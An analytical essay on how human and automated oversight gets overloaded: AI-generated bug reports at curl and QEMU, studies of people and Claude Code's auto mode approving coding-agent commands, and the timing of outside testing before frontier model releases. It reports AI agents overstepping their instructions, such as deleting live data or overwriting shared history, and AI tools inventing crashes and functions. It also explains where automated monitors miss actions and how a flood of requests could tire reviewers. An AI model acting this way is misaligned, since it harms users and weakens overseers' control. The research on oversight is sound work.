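curl is open source, so anyone can read its code and look for mistakes. A mistake of any kind is a *bug*, and a bug that an attacker could use to do harm is a *vulnerability*. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes what happens when someone thinks they have found a vulnerability. They file a private report through the website HackerOne, so that attackers don't learn of the flaw before there is a fix. A team of seven experienced maintainers tests the claim, questions the reporter and decides whether the problem is a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or nothing at all. This takes anything from hours to several days and usually involves several of the seven.

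Most reports go no further, but if the team confirms a vulnerability, it also grades the severity as low, medium, high or critical, writes a fix, works out which past versions contain the flaw and publishes an advisory. The flaw gets a number in CVE, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, and security staff around the world then have to update their copies of curl.

Finding possible flaws has become far cheaper than checking them. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a set of slides, Stenberg quotes the company Contrast Security on an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. If an engineer spent half an hour on each, checking them all would cost $128,000, or $36 per finding. Half an hour is a low estimate by curl's standards.

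### False reports and the end of curl's bounty

For more than six years, curl paid bounties for vulnerabilities, ranging from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to the Linux news site LWN. Stenberg's totals for the first six years list 520 reports, of which 78 were vulnerabilities, 104 were ordinary bugs and only 11 were "AI slop", the common name for careless AI-generated material.

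False AI-written reports became much more common during 2025. One example in the October slides named a function that did not exist, described a crash that did not happen and included a record of a debugging session that nobody had run. Such reports were polite, confident and well formatted, so a maintainer had to investigate before dismissing them. At the start of February 2026, Stenberg estimated that they made up 30 to 70 percent of submissions. The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30.

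Stenberg called this "terror reporting", but didn't think most senders meant harm. He suspected they wanted the money, and he noted in his February slides that many believed they had a real case, because they trusted the AI and couldn't tell when it was wrong. A bounty encourages this optimism, since the sender loses almost nothing if a report is bad and might earn thousands of dollars if it is good. Even after the bounty ended, Stenberg described in his weekly email of 14 August 2026 a researcher whose AI had "grossly misled" them.

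curl ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 and moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Eleven days later, Stenberg wrote that fewer reports were arriving but that some were still slop. GitHub turned out to be badly suited to private reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, without the bounty.

### When the reports became true

The reports changed in March. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI.

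| | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | False AI-written reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six years of the bounty | under 2 a week on average | 15% | 2% |
| September 2025 to January 2026 | 3 to 4 a week | 3% to 5% | 30% to 70% (estimate) |
| April 2026 | about twice the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% | hardly any |

The maintainers now had more work than during the worst of the slop. In *The pressure* (May 2026), Stenberg reported more than one submission a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. He was spending almost all his time on them, on top of a 50-hour week, and for the first time his wife had raised concerns about his hours. The team tried to clear reports as fast as they came in, because a growing list of possible security holes was a mental burden.

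The flow of reports eased in August, then picked up again. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced a record batch of fixes for 14 October. In his weekly email of 24 October 2026, Stenberg counted another thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities and described a spell of about ten new reports a day. By mid-November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, more than in the first six years of the bounty combined.

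True reports can therefore exhaust reviewers just as false ones can, and they take longer to handle. If a maintainer needs three hours to dismiss a false report and eight to handle a true one, a week with two of each would take 22 hours. Filtering out every false report would save only six of those hours. If the number of reports then doubled to eight, all of them true, the work would rise to 64 hours, nearly three times the original load. Ten true reports a day for seven days would take 560 hours, or 14 people working full time.

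### Forty-five findings in one email

One delivery in November shows why accurate reports can still be a poor use of a reviewer's time. curl had joined OSS-Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic uses AI to search important open-source programs for vulnerabilities. Early on 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 of them, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity. It also listed 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the team's verdict on the 45:

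| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these reports proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 pointed to something that needed fixing, so by the usual standard these were good reports. They were also "excessively long", and no user had ever run into most of the problems. AI tools tend to find odd combinations of curl's many options that nobody is likely to use. Two weeks later, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed, and Stenberg was wondering whether curl should stay in the program if the findings remained this trivial.

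Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that a real vulnerability endangers curl's users no matter who or what found it, so he rejects the frequent advice to ignore anything written with AI. Following that advice would have left open a flaw that a researcher at Anthropic, using the same scanner, reported on 15 September. It could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely, but the flaw was one of curl's worst in years, and the team brought its next release forward by two weeks to fix it.

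Rejecting a report also takes work. The CVE program lets reporters appeal, and one did so in February 2026 over a bug that curl considered too far-fetched to count as a vulnerability. MITRE, which runs the program, asked curl for its reasons three times before agreeing with curl in June.

### QEMU's neglected corners

QEMU is a program that lets one computer imitate another, and many companies use it to run virtual machines. Its developers saw bug reports rise sharply from about March 2026, the month curl's reports changed. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, says one reporter filed 120 plausible issues within a few minutes. Checking them at half an hour each would take one person a week and a half.

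Another report ran to nearly 4,000 words, though its point fits in one sentence. If someone tampers with the data while a virtual machine is moving between two computers, the receiving program shuts down. Bennée, a QEMU developer, couldn't tell whether this was serious and thought a specialist would have to decide. Such length is partly due to QEMU's report forms, which ask for as much relevant detail as possible because people used to leave out what developers needed. AI agents fill in every field and often add a long analysis of the cause.

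Nearly half of QEMU's open confidential issues concern parts of the code that few people maintain. Volunteers have sorted these issues, but probably nobody will ever work on them. About two-thirds of the code has maintainers who can review changes and handle bugs, and the paid ones concentrate on the parts where an attacker could do the most damage. An AI tool can search the neglected parts just as easily and is more likely to find bugs there, so reports pile up where QEMU has the fewest people to read them.

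Some of the issues came from dormant accounts that suddenly began to post, and QEMU reported those accounts to its hosting service as spam. This looks more like deliberate flooding than anything else in these cases. But someone trying to help could also file 120 issues in minutes by pointing an agent at the whole program, and Bennée does not suggest that anyone was trying to wear out the developers. Attackers still benefit from a backlog, because they can find the same flaws with the same tools and exploit them before a fix is ready.

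### Google's pause and the Linux Foundation survey

Large companies have run short of reviewers too. Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty program after 1 October 2026, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026). Google said automated reports had put too much strain on its reviewers and that the "vast majority" were invalid. It is still processing earlier reports and accepting new ones about the software supply chain, where one flaw can spread to many other programs. It plans to announce the program's future in early 2027.

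Stenberg called slop practically gone that same month. One likely reason for the difference is that Google was still paying for bug reports. Google may also be counting more kinds of report as worthless. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported that when Google tightened its rules in March, it complained of bugs with little security impact as well as invented ones. Curl would count the low-impact bugs as true but unimportant.

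In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, respondents estimated that about one in four proposed code changes was low quality or AI-generated (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third. The survey covered code changes rather than security reports, and the sample was small. The estimates combine bad work with work that merely involved AI, so they don't show how many changes were bad. Large projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews, and their maintainers now worry more about burnout than about code quality.

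Most of the contributors seem to be trying to do good work. In a survey, six in ten said they check AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it, and very few admitted to submitting it unchecked. Respondents may have overstated how careful they are, but even careful contributors add to the queue of submissions awaiting review.

### What the remedies achieved

Ending payment probably discourages false reports more than true ones, since researchers still get public credit for a vulnerability and companies that sell AI security tools can advertise what they find. At curl, the number of reports dropped at first, but by April twice as many were arriving as in 2025, from people who expected no money. The quality of reports also improved, but it is hard to say how much of this came from ending the bounty, because better AI tools appeared within weeks of it. Asked what curl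 had done, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Developers from 27 other projects told him they had seen the same trend, which supports his explanation.

Google has cut some rewards for reporting flaws in its Chrome browser to a tenth of what they were, SecurityWeek reports, but a complete attack on the browser can still earn $250,000. People therefore have less incentive to send in easy flaws but still have reason to look for serious ones.

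Many projects ask for a *reproducer*, a small program or script that triggers the flaw. This requirement would have stopped much of the slop of 2025, because an invented crash can't be reproduced. It is less effective against today's reports, because AI tools can write a working reproducer after a prompt or two. All 45 findings from OSS-Scanner came with one. A reproducer proves that the program misbehaves, but maintainers still have to work out whether an attacker could exploit the flaw, which takes much longer. Google began to demand stronger proof in March, such as a reproducer or a fix that the project had already accepted, but six months later it stopped taking most reports.

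Asking for a patch, the code that fixes the flaw, should save more time, because the maintainers would otherwise have to write it. Bennée adds that a patch often explains a problem better than pages of description. But someone has to check the patch too. A few of OSS-Scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to study the report and write the fix. In October curl was also receiving many more AI-assisted code changes, some from people who apparently didn't understand what their agent had written.

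Stenberg's *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026) suggests an easier test of whether senders understand their own reports. Each report should begin with a short paragraph, written by a person, explaining the problem and the harm it could do. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* likewise asks for brief explanations in the sender's own words. Such requests have had little effect so far, since reports in October still ran to hundreds of lines.

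After a surge in code changes, curl now lets each contributor have only two proposals open at once, whether or not they use AI. A similar limit on bug reports would have stopped QEMU's 120 issues, unless the sender opened more accounts. It would do little at curl, where most reporters have never written to the project before, and it could hold back the most useful reporters. The security company Aisle had sent most of the reports waiting at curl in early September, and its engineers have found 35 of the project's published vulnerabilities, more than anyone else. A limit that rises as a sender's reports prove correct would restrict unproven senders while letting reliable ones such as Aisle send more.

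In July 2026, curl tried the boldest remedy and accepted no reports at all. The maintainers rested and returned to work they had neglected. They feared a flood of reports when they reopened on 3 August, but in his weekly email of 8 August, Stenberg counted only seven that week, one of them a vulnerability. The pause relieved the team, but the relief lasted only until September. Nobody yet knows whether attackers used flaws that a researcher would otherwise have reported in July. A project can take that risk for a month if its recent flaws have been minor, but a regulator that receives reports of dangerous AI behavior could not.

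AI can also help with *triage*, the first sorting of reports. QEMU's developers are trying it out for sending each report to the right person, and three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey use AI to help check submissions, usually to summarize a change or look for errors in its logic. People still make the decision, whereas some coding agents now use AI systems in place of human approval. Letting AI judge severity calls for caution. OSS-Scanner described 45 findings as vulnerabilities, and the curl team agreed with five. An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the team accepted one. A triage program that overrated problems in the same way would pass nearly everything on to the maintainers.

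curl and QEMU have both tried to share the work among more people. In June QEMU replaced an email address that depended on one volunteer with confidential reports that all project members can see. curl went further on 26 October and began to handle flaws of low and medium severity in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that these account for more than 90 percent of reports. He admits that each report takes as much work as before, and that attackers will learn of minor flaws a little earlier. In return, outsiders can help to judge reports and check fixes. The team reached a first verdict on all 45 OSS-Scanner findings within two weeks, but Stenberg gives the credit to curl's own maintainers, so the new help had yet to make much difference. Openness also can't produce experts for code that nobody maintains.

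The curl team has had more immediate success with a stricter definition of a vulnerability. It now treats many far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs, which still need fixing but don't need an advisory or set off updates around the world. The danger is that tired reviewers will make the definition too strict.

None of these measures adds people who can fix code. The Internet Bug Bounty, which several software companies fund, put 80 percent of its payouts toward finding flaws and 20 percent toward fixing them before it stopped taking submissions in spring 2026, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026). Stenberg would like the companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers. During the July pause, curl kept helping customers with paid support contracts, but no companies bought one, though worried companies had good reason to.

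## People approving the actions of coding agents

A person using a *coding agent*, a program that writes and runs software on request, may have to judge its next step in seconds, whereas the maintainers of curl can spend hours or days on a bug report. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files, install other programs and run commands, so a bad step can delete a database or publish a password before anyone reads the finished code. The usual safeguard is the *permission prompt*, where the agent pauses, shows the user its next step, and waits for a yes or no.

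In manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Agents can produce hundreds of these prompts in a session, most of them for harmless steps. Many prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine, though approving it permits whatever the script contains. The paper covers 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and the user's review contributed to the failure in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do.

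Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62 percent of Claude Code's users have at some point turned approval prompts off or told the program to stop prompting them about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts off. When prompts do appear, users approve 97 percent of requests.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 percent of them. To measure how well people notice danger, researchers need an experiment in which they know which commands are dangerous.

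### One dangerous command in each session

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with an agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer.

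| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89 percent. Having a person answer every prompt as well would have added only six catches in 1,053 sessions, for a combined total of 943, or 89.6 percent. A second check was most needed on the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, and people did even worse than usual on those. If people and auto mode had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of them (13.6 percent) instead of six.

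Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's blocking rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers missed about 83 percent of the commands even when they had seen few prompts. Some may not have recognized the danger, and others may never have read the prompts closely.

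Fatigue may not explain all of the decline. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been faster, less careful readers from the start.

When Claude describes how it intends to carry out a task and asks for approval, users reject 39 percent of its plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and concern something users care about, whether the agent has understood the job. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because people often reject a plan when they want a different feature or a simpler design. The 39 percent shows that users are paying attention, but not that they would spot a dangerous step in a plan.

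### How much weight the study can bear

The testers were not protecting their own work, and they may reasonably have assumed that nothing important could break in a test environment. That would make them less careful than a developer with access to a company's customer records. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the dangerous commands were meant to be obvious, both of which should have made the commands easier to catch. It is hard to say which effect was larger, so 13.6 percent is not a reliable estimate for developers at work.

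Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

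Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study while announcing that auto mode would become the default on most plans, and it told customers that teams using auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not keep them safe, but he pointed out that auto mode still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the announcement's claim that hidden instructions in web pages and files had failed to hijack Claude in all 720 attempts.

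In an independent experiment the same month, people were much better at refusing. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unnecessary ones.

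Yan's study used only 18 prompts, and each described an action in plain language. More than a third of the requests were excessive, so participants often had reason to say no, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered most. Yan's definition of a mistake is also debatable. For example, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many may have welcomed.

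### Reviewing the finished code

Besides approving coding agents' commands, people review the finished code before adding it to a project. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by agents in public projects. The 11,429 reviews covered about seven months of 2025. The researchers compared the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth.

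| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers got used to agents' code and inspected it less. The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half, which suggests a growing backlog.

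The rival explanation is that the code improved. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers did not measure code quality. Better code would earn more approvals and fewer comments, so the drop in comments fits both explanations. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, which rules out a general loosening of standards but is also what one would expect if only the agents had improved.

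Some evidence points to habituation. The number of agent changes a person had already reviewed predicted approval better than the date did, and reviewers who worked with several agents became more lenient toward three of them by similar amounts. However, each person's experience grew as the months passed, so the effects of experience and time are hard to separate. Approval rose and comments fell, but the study does not show that reviewers became worse at finding faults.

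Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) could measure that directly in *Looks Fine to Me* because they planted the faults. In their laboratory study, 36 people each used an agent to complete six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a mistake that the supplied tests did not detect. For instance, one billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

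Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they checked more than the study required, but many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. Participants did not always notice a defect even when their own test exposed it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

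These participants did not have hundreds of approvals to get through. Limiting the number of decisions would give them more time, but they would still need to know which test to run. Programming skill did help, with beginners fixing about 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, although the groups had only six and seven people.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its permission prompts without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the remaining developers, 67 percent said the same, which was not a significant difference. Of the developers who knew of security or privacy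 problems involving agents, 70 percent approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who did not.

Some of these approvals may be sensible, because a familiar, harmless command doesn't need close review. But someone who reads every line of the finished code can still miss a command that copied a password to another computer, because the command leaves no trace in the code. Only 20 percent of the developers kept or checked a log of the agent's actions. The answers depend on how accurately developers described their own habits.

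*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), another study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since people may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. A program that learned permissions from a user's past clicks could therefore treat approvals the user gave while tired as lasting preferences.

### What automated reviewers miss

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes auto mode, which lets the agent read files and edit those in the current project without further review, since users can undo such edits. A separate AI model reviews most other actions, including commands and web requests. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

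The review has two stages. A quick yes-or-no check blocks anything doubtful, and the model then reasons more carefully about the blocked actions. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 percent to 0.4 percent. If auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user.

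In the March tests, auto mode missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded the user had agreed to the action. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

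Independent researchers found far more misses when they deliberately made the user's wishes unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as deleting old files or canceling jobs, without fully specifying which ones. Auto mode let through 81 percent of the actions that went beyond what the user had meant to allow, partly because more than a third of all the changes were file edits inside the project, which auto mode doesn't review. Of the overreaching actions it did review, it still let through 70 percent.

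In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested three products on the same tasks in November. The automated reviewers approved between 54 and 93 percent of the out-of-scope actions. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, for example that the agent could delete only the current user's files in a certain project. They had the reviewers judge the same actions again, with and without this sentence.

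| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | 8% | 20% to 26% | 20% |
| Permitted actions blocked, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| Permitted actions blocked, limits stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Most of the original misses therefore came from missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. Replacing the reviewer with a more powerful model did not reliably help, because no model has access to a limit that the user has never stated.

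This qualifies the 89 percent from the August study, where the commands were clearly dangerous. An automated reviewer seems much better than a hurried person at recognizing a command that almost nobody would want. The user has an advantage when a command is harmful only because it isn't what they meant, such as one that deletes a colleague's files instead of their own. They lose that advantage if they don't read the prompt.

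### How much to pass to a person

The *escalation rate* is the share of actions that an automated reviewer passes to a person instead of deciding on them itself. OpenAI says Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with its automated reviewer than in manual mode. Turan used a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) to study which escalation rate would be safest if the person gets tired.

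Turan assumes that a reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests and then declines steadily:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, requests reviewed − capacity)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls to 60 percent at the 45th request and 20 percent at the 65th, and stays at 20 percent after that.

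Turan applied this to 125 agent actions, 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. An AI model gave each action a risk score. Actions below a chosen score went ahead, and the rest went to the simulated reviewer. A low escalation rate lets dangerous actions through without review, while a high one tires the reviewer. The table shows the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

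| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at that rate | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, sending the reviewer 80 of the 125 actions is safer than sending all of them. No real people took part, and Turan chose the formula rather than fitting it to data. The advantage of escalating less follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The percentages are high partly because Turan chose difficult actions, which the AI model scored poorly.

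The August study suggests that fresh reviewers catch far fewer dangerous actions than assumed. If a fresh reviewer catches only 17 percent of them, at least 83 percent will get through at any escalation rate, because Turan's automated reviewer can only allow an action or ask a person about it. Escalating less would help a little, but most of the protection would have to come from letting the automated reviewer block actions itself.

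In the simulation, harmless requests also use up the person's capacity to review. Suppose one harmful action follows 50 routine ones. If the automated reviewer escalates 88 percent of the routine actions, the person has already answered 44 requests and misses the harmful one about 40 percent of the time. The person still catches it after answering 13 requests, which is the number when only 26 percent are escalated. This is a good reason not to ask people about routine actions, whether the requests come from an ordinary long task or from an agent that floods the person with them deliberately.

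The studies of real people measured only the effects of overload. In Anthropic's experiment and the laboratory study, researchers chose where the dangerous command or faulty code would appear, and there is no sign in the review data that the agents were trying to tire anyone. An agent that can choose when to act could do more damage than one would expect from these averages.

### Fewer and weightier decisions

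If an automated reviewer handles routine actions, people can concentrate on decisions where their knowledge matters, such as which limits to state at the start of a task. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the limits included, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25 to 94 percent for Claude Code, 34 to 99 percent for Codex and 21 to 49 percent for Qwen Code.

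Real users wouldn't do as well, because the researchers took the limits from the answer key, where they were always complete and correct. An agent could make up some of the difference by asking about the limits before it starts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65 percent wanted a pause before changes to critical or security-sensitive code.

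Some products let users approve a whole plan instead of each step, an approach covered in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The 39 percent rejection rate suggests that people take plans seriously. But an agent can depart from its plan, and a plan to "clean up the test data" may be as ambiguous as the original request. An automated reviewer would still have to compare each action with what the user approved.

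Showing people fewer prompts doesn't always improve their decisions. Yan had an AI model approve eight of the 18 actions for one group of participants, who decided on the other ten, including all seven unnecessary ones. This group blocked 53.9 percent of the unnecessary actions, no better than the 59.6 percent blocked by the group that decided on all 18. The result suggests that people also need a clear reason to refuse. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so cutting hundreds of prompts might still help.

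Another group set permanent rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, choosing whether to allow the action, forbid it or be asked each time. They blocked only about 40 percent of the unnecessary actions. Participants mostly used the rules to postpone decisions. For 114 of 140 rules they chose to be asked, and then they approved two-thirds of the unnecessary requests that came up. Some of the difference between groups may be due to recruitment, because Yan added people to this group later without random assignment.

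For the most harmful actions, it may be safer not to offer quick approval. Auto mode never approves sending secrets or private code to outsiders, so a user who wants to do so must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The extra effort makes it hard to agree without thinking. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if the reviews are rare and unhurried, since testers clicking through ordinary prompts caught only about one in seven dangerous commands.

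### Rotation and planted test cases

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too much agent-written code, and rechecking long runs of approvals from one person, but they tested neither idea. Judging roughly from the August study, replacing people before they reach 50 permission prompts might raise the catch rate from 5 percent to 17 percent at best, which would still leave most dangerous commands undetected. A new person also has to learn what the agent is doing, and many developers have no colleague available to take over.

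Planted test cases address a different problem, people's tendency to overlook things they rarely see. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Airport security has long used planted tests. X-ray machines can insert images of fake weapons into pictures of real bags, then show screeners whether they caught the fake.

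In a later study, published in 2013, Wolfe and other colleagues tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners. At first, no more than one simulated bag in 20 contained a threat, and the screeners received no feedback. In the next block, half the bags contained a threat, and the screeners learned after each one whether they had been right. They detected a larger share of the threats in this block, and when threats became rare again, they still did better than at the start.

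A developer could get similar practice from a short exercise before a long session, with many dangerous commands and immediate feedback. Scattering a few fake commands among real prompts would take less time, but the airport study doesn't show whether so few would keep anyone alert. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests the effect could fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the agent's code had visibly failed in the task immediately before, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had just six people, so this is weak evidence.

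Feedback may have had a longer effect. After three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had really worked. They fixed 28 percent of the silent defects before this feedback and 51 percent afterwards. But they also had more practice by then, and the study had no group without feedback, so it is unclear how much the feedback contributed.

Planted cases must be safe to approve, as in Anthropic's study, where approving one by mistake ran nothing dangerous. The program should also tell the person about the test as soon as they answer. Otherwise someone might reject a fake command, assume the agent was at fault and spend an hour investigating. If the fakes are easy to recognize, people will learn to spot them and go on approving real commands that are dangerous.

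Even if planted cases didn't make people more alert, they would measure how many dangers a reviewer catches, which an approval rate cannot. Researchers could also use them to settle the question that *Habituation at the Gate* left open, by giving equally difficult faulty changes to reviewers in their first and seventh months. If reviewers caught fewer in the seventh month, better code from the agents could not explain the drop.

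## The timing and volume of AI model releases

The release of a new AI model strains many overseers at once, much as a coding agent can wear out one user in an afternoon. Outside testers get the model for a limited time beforehand, and on release day everyone else gets a system card that may run to hundreds of pages. The developer usually chooses when testers get access and when the model is released. It could choose these dates to escape scrutiny or just to keep up with a competitor.

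### How long outside testers get

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing. Public records allow a partial check of that report. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. Claude did the research, and a person spot-checked it. The table includes six releases from that list, plus Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 from their developers' own documents. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test advanced models, and SecureBio specializes in biological risks. A *red team* attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

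| Model | Release | Outside access before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR: 7 days, with an earlier version |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR: 4 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK institute: 7 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Unnamed testers, with an earlier version: length not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK institute: 8 days. US center: one week |
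| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK institute: 3 working days. US center: one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio: 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 (limited), 9 July 2026 (general) | Four private red teams: 23 days before the limited release, 36 before the general one |

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, though it did not disclose how long each expert had the model. By September 2024, METR had only six days to test o1-preview. Outside testing periods probably shrank, but most of the drop came before 2025. Since then, OpenAI's testing periods have ranged from a week to more than a month, without a clear trend. Anthropic's testing periods on record have been about a week or shorter.

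Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 meet that standard. The four red teams that had GPT-5.6 for longest were trying to get around its safeguards, which is a narrower job than finding out what the model can do.

A short testing period can leave an evaluator without a result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, received two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, less than two weeks before the launch. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to design, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in its own system card, which suggests it was not trying to hide the gap.

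Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes outside tests but does not name the testers, which leaves readers with less to check. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that if the testers were named, they could at least confirm Google's basic facts on release day.

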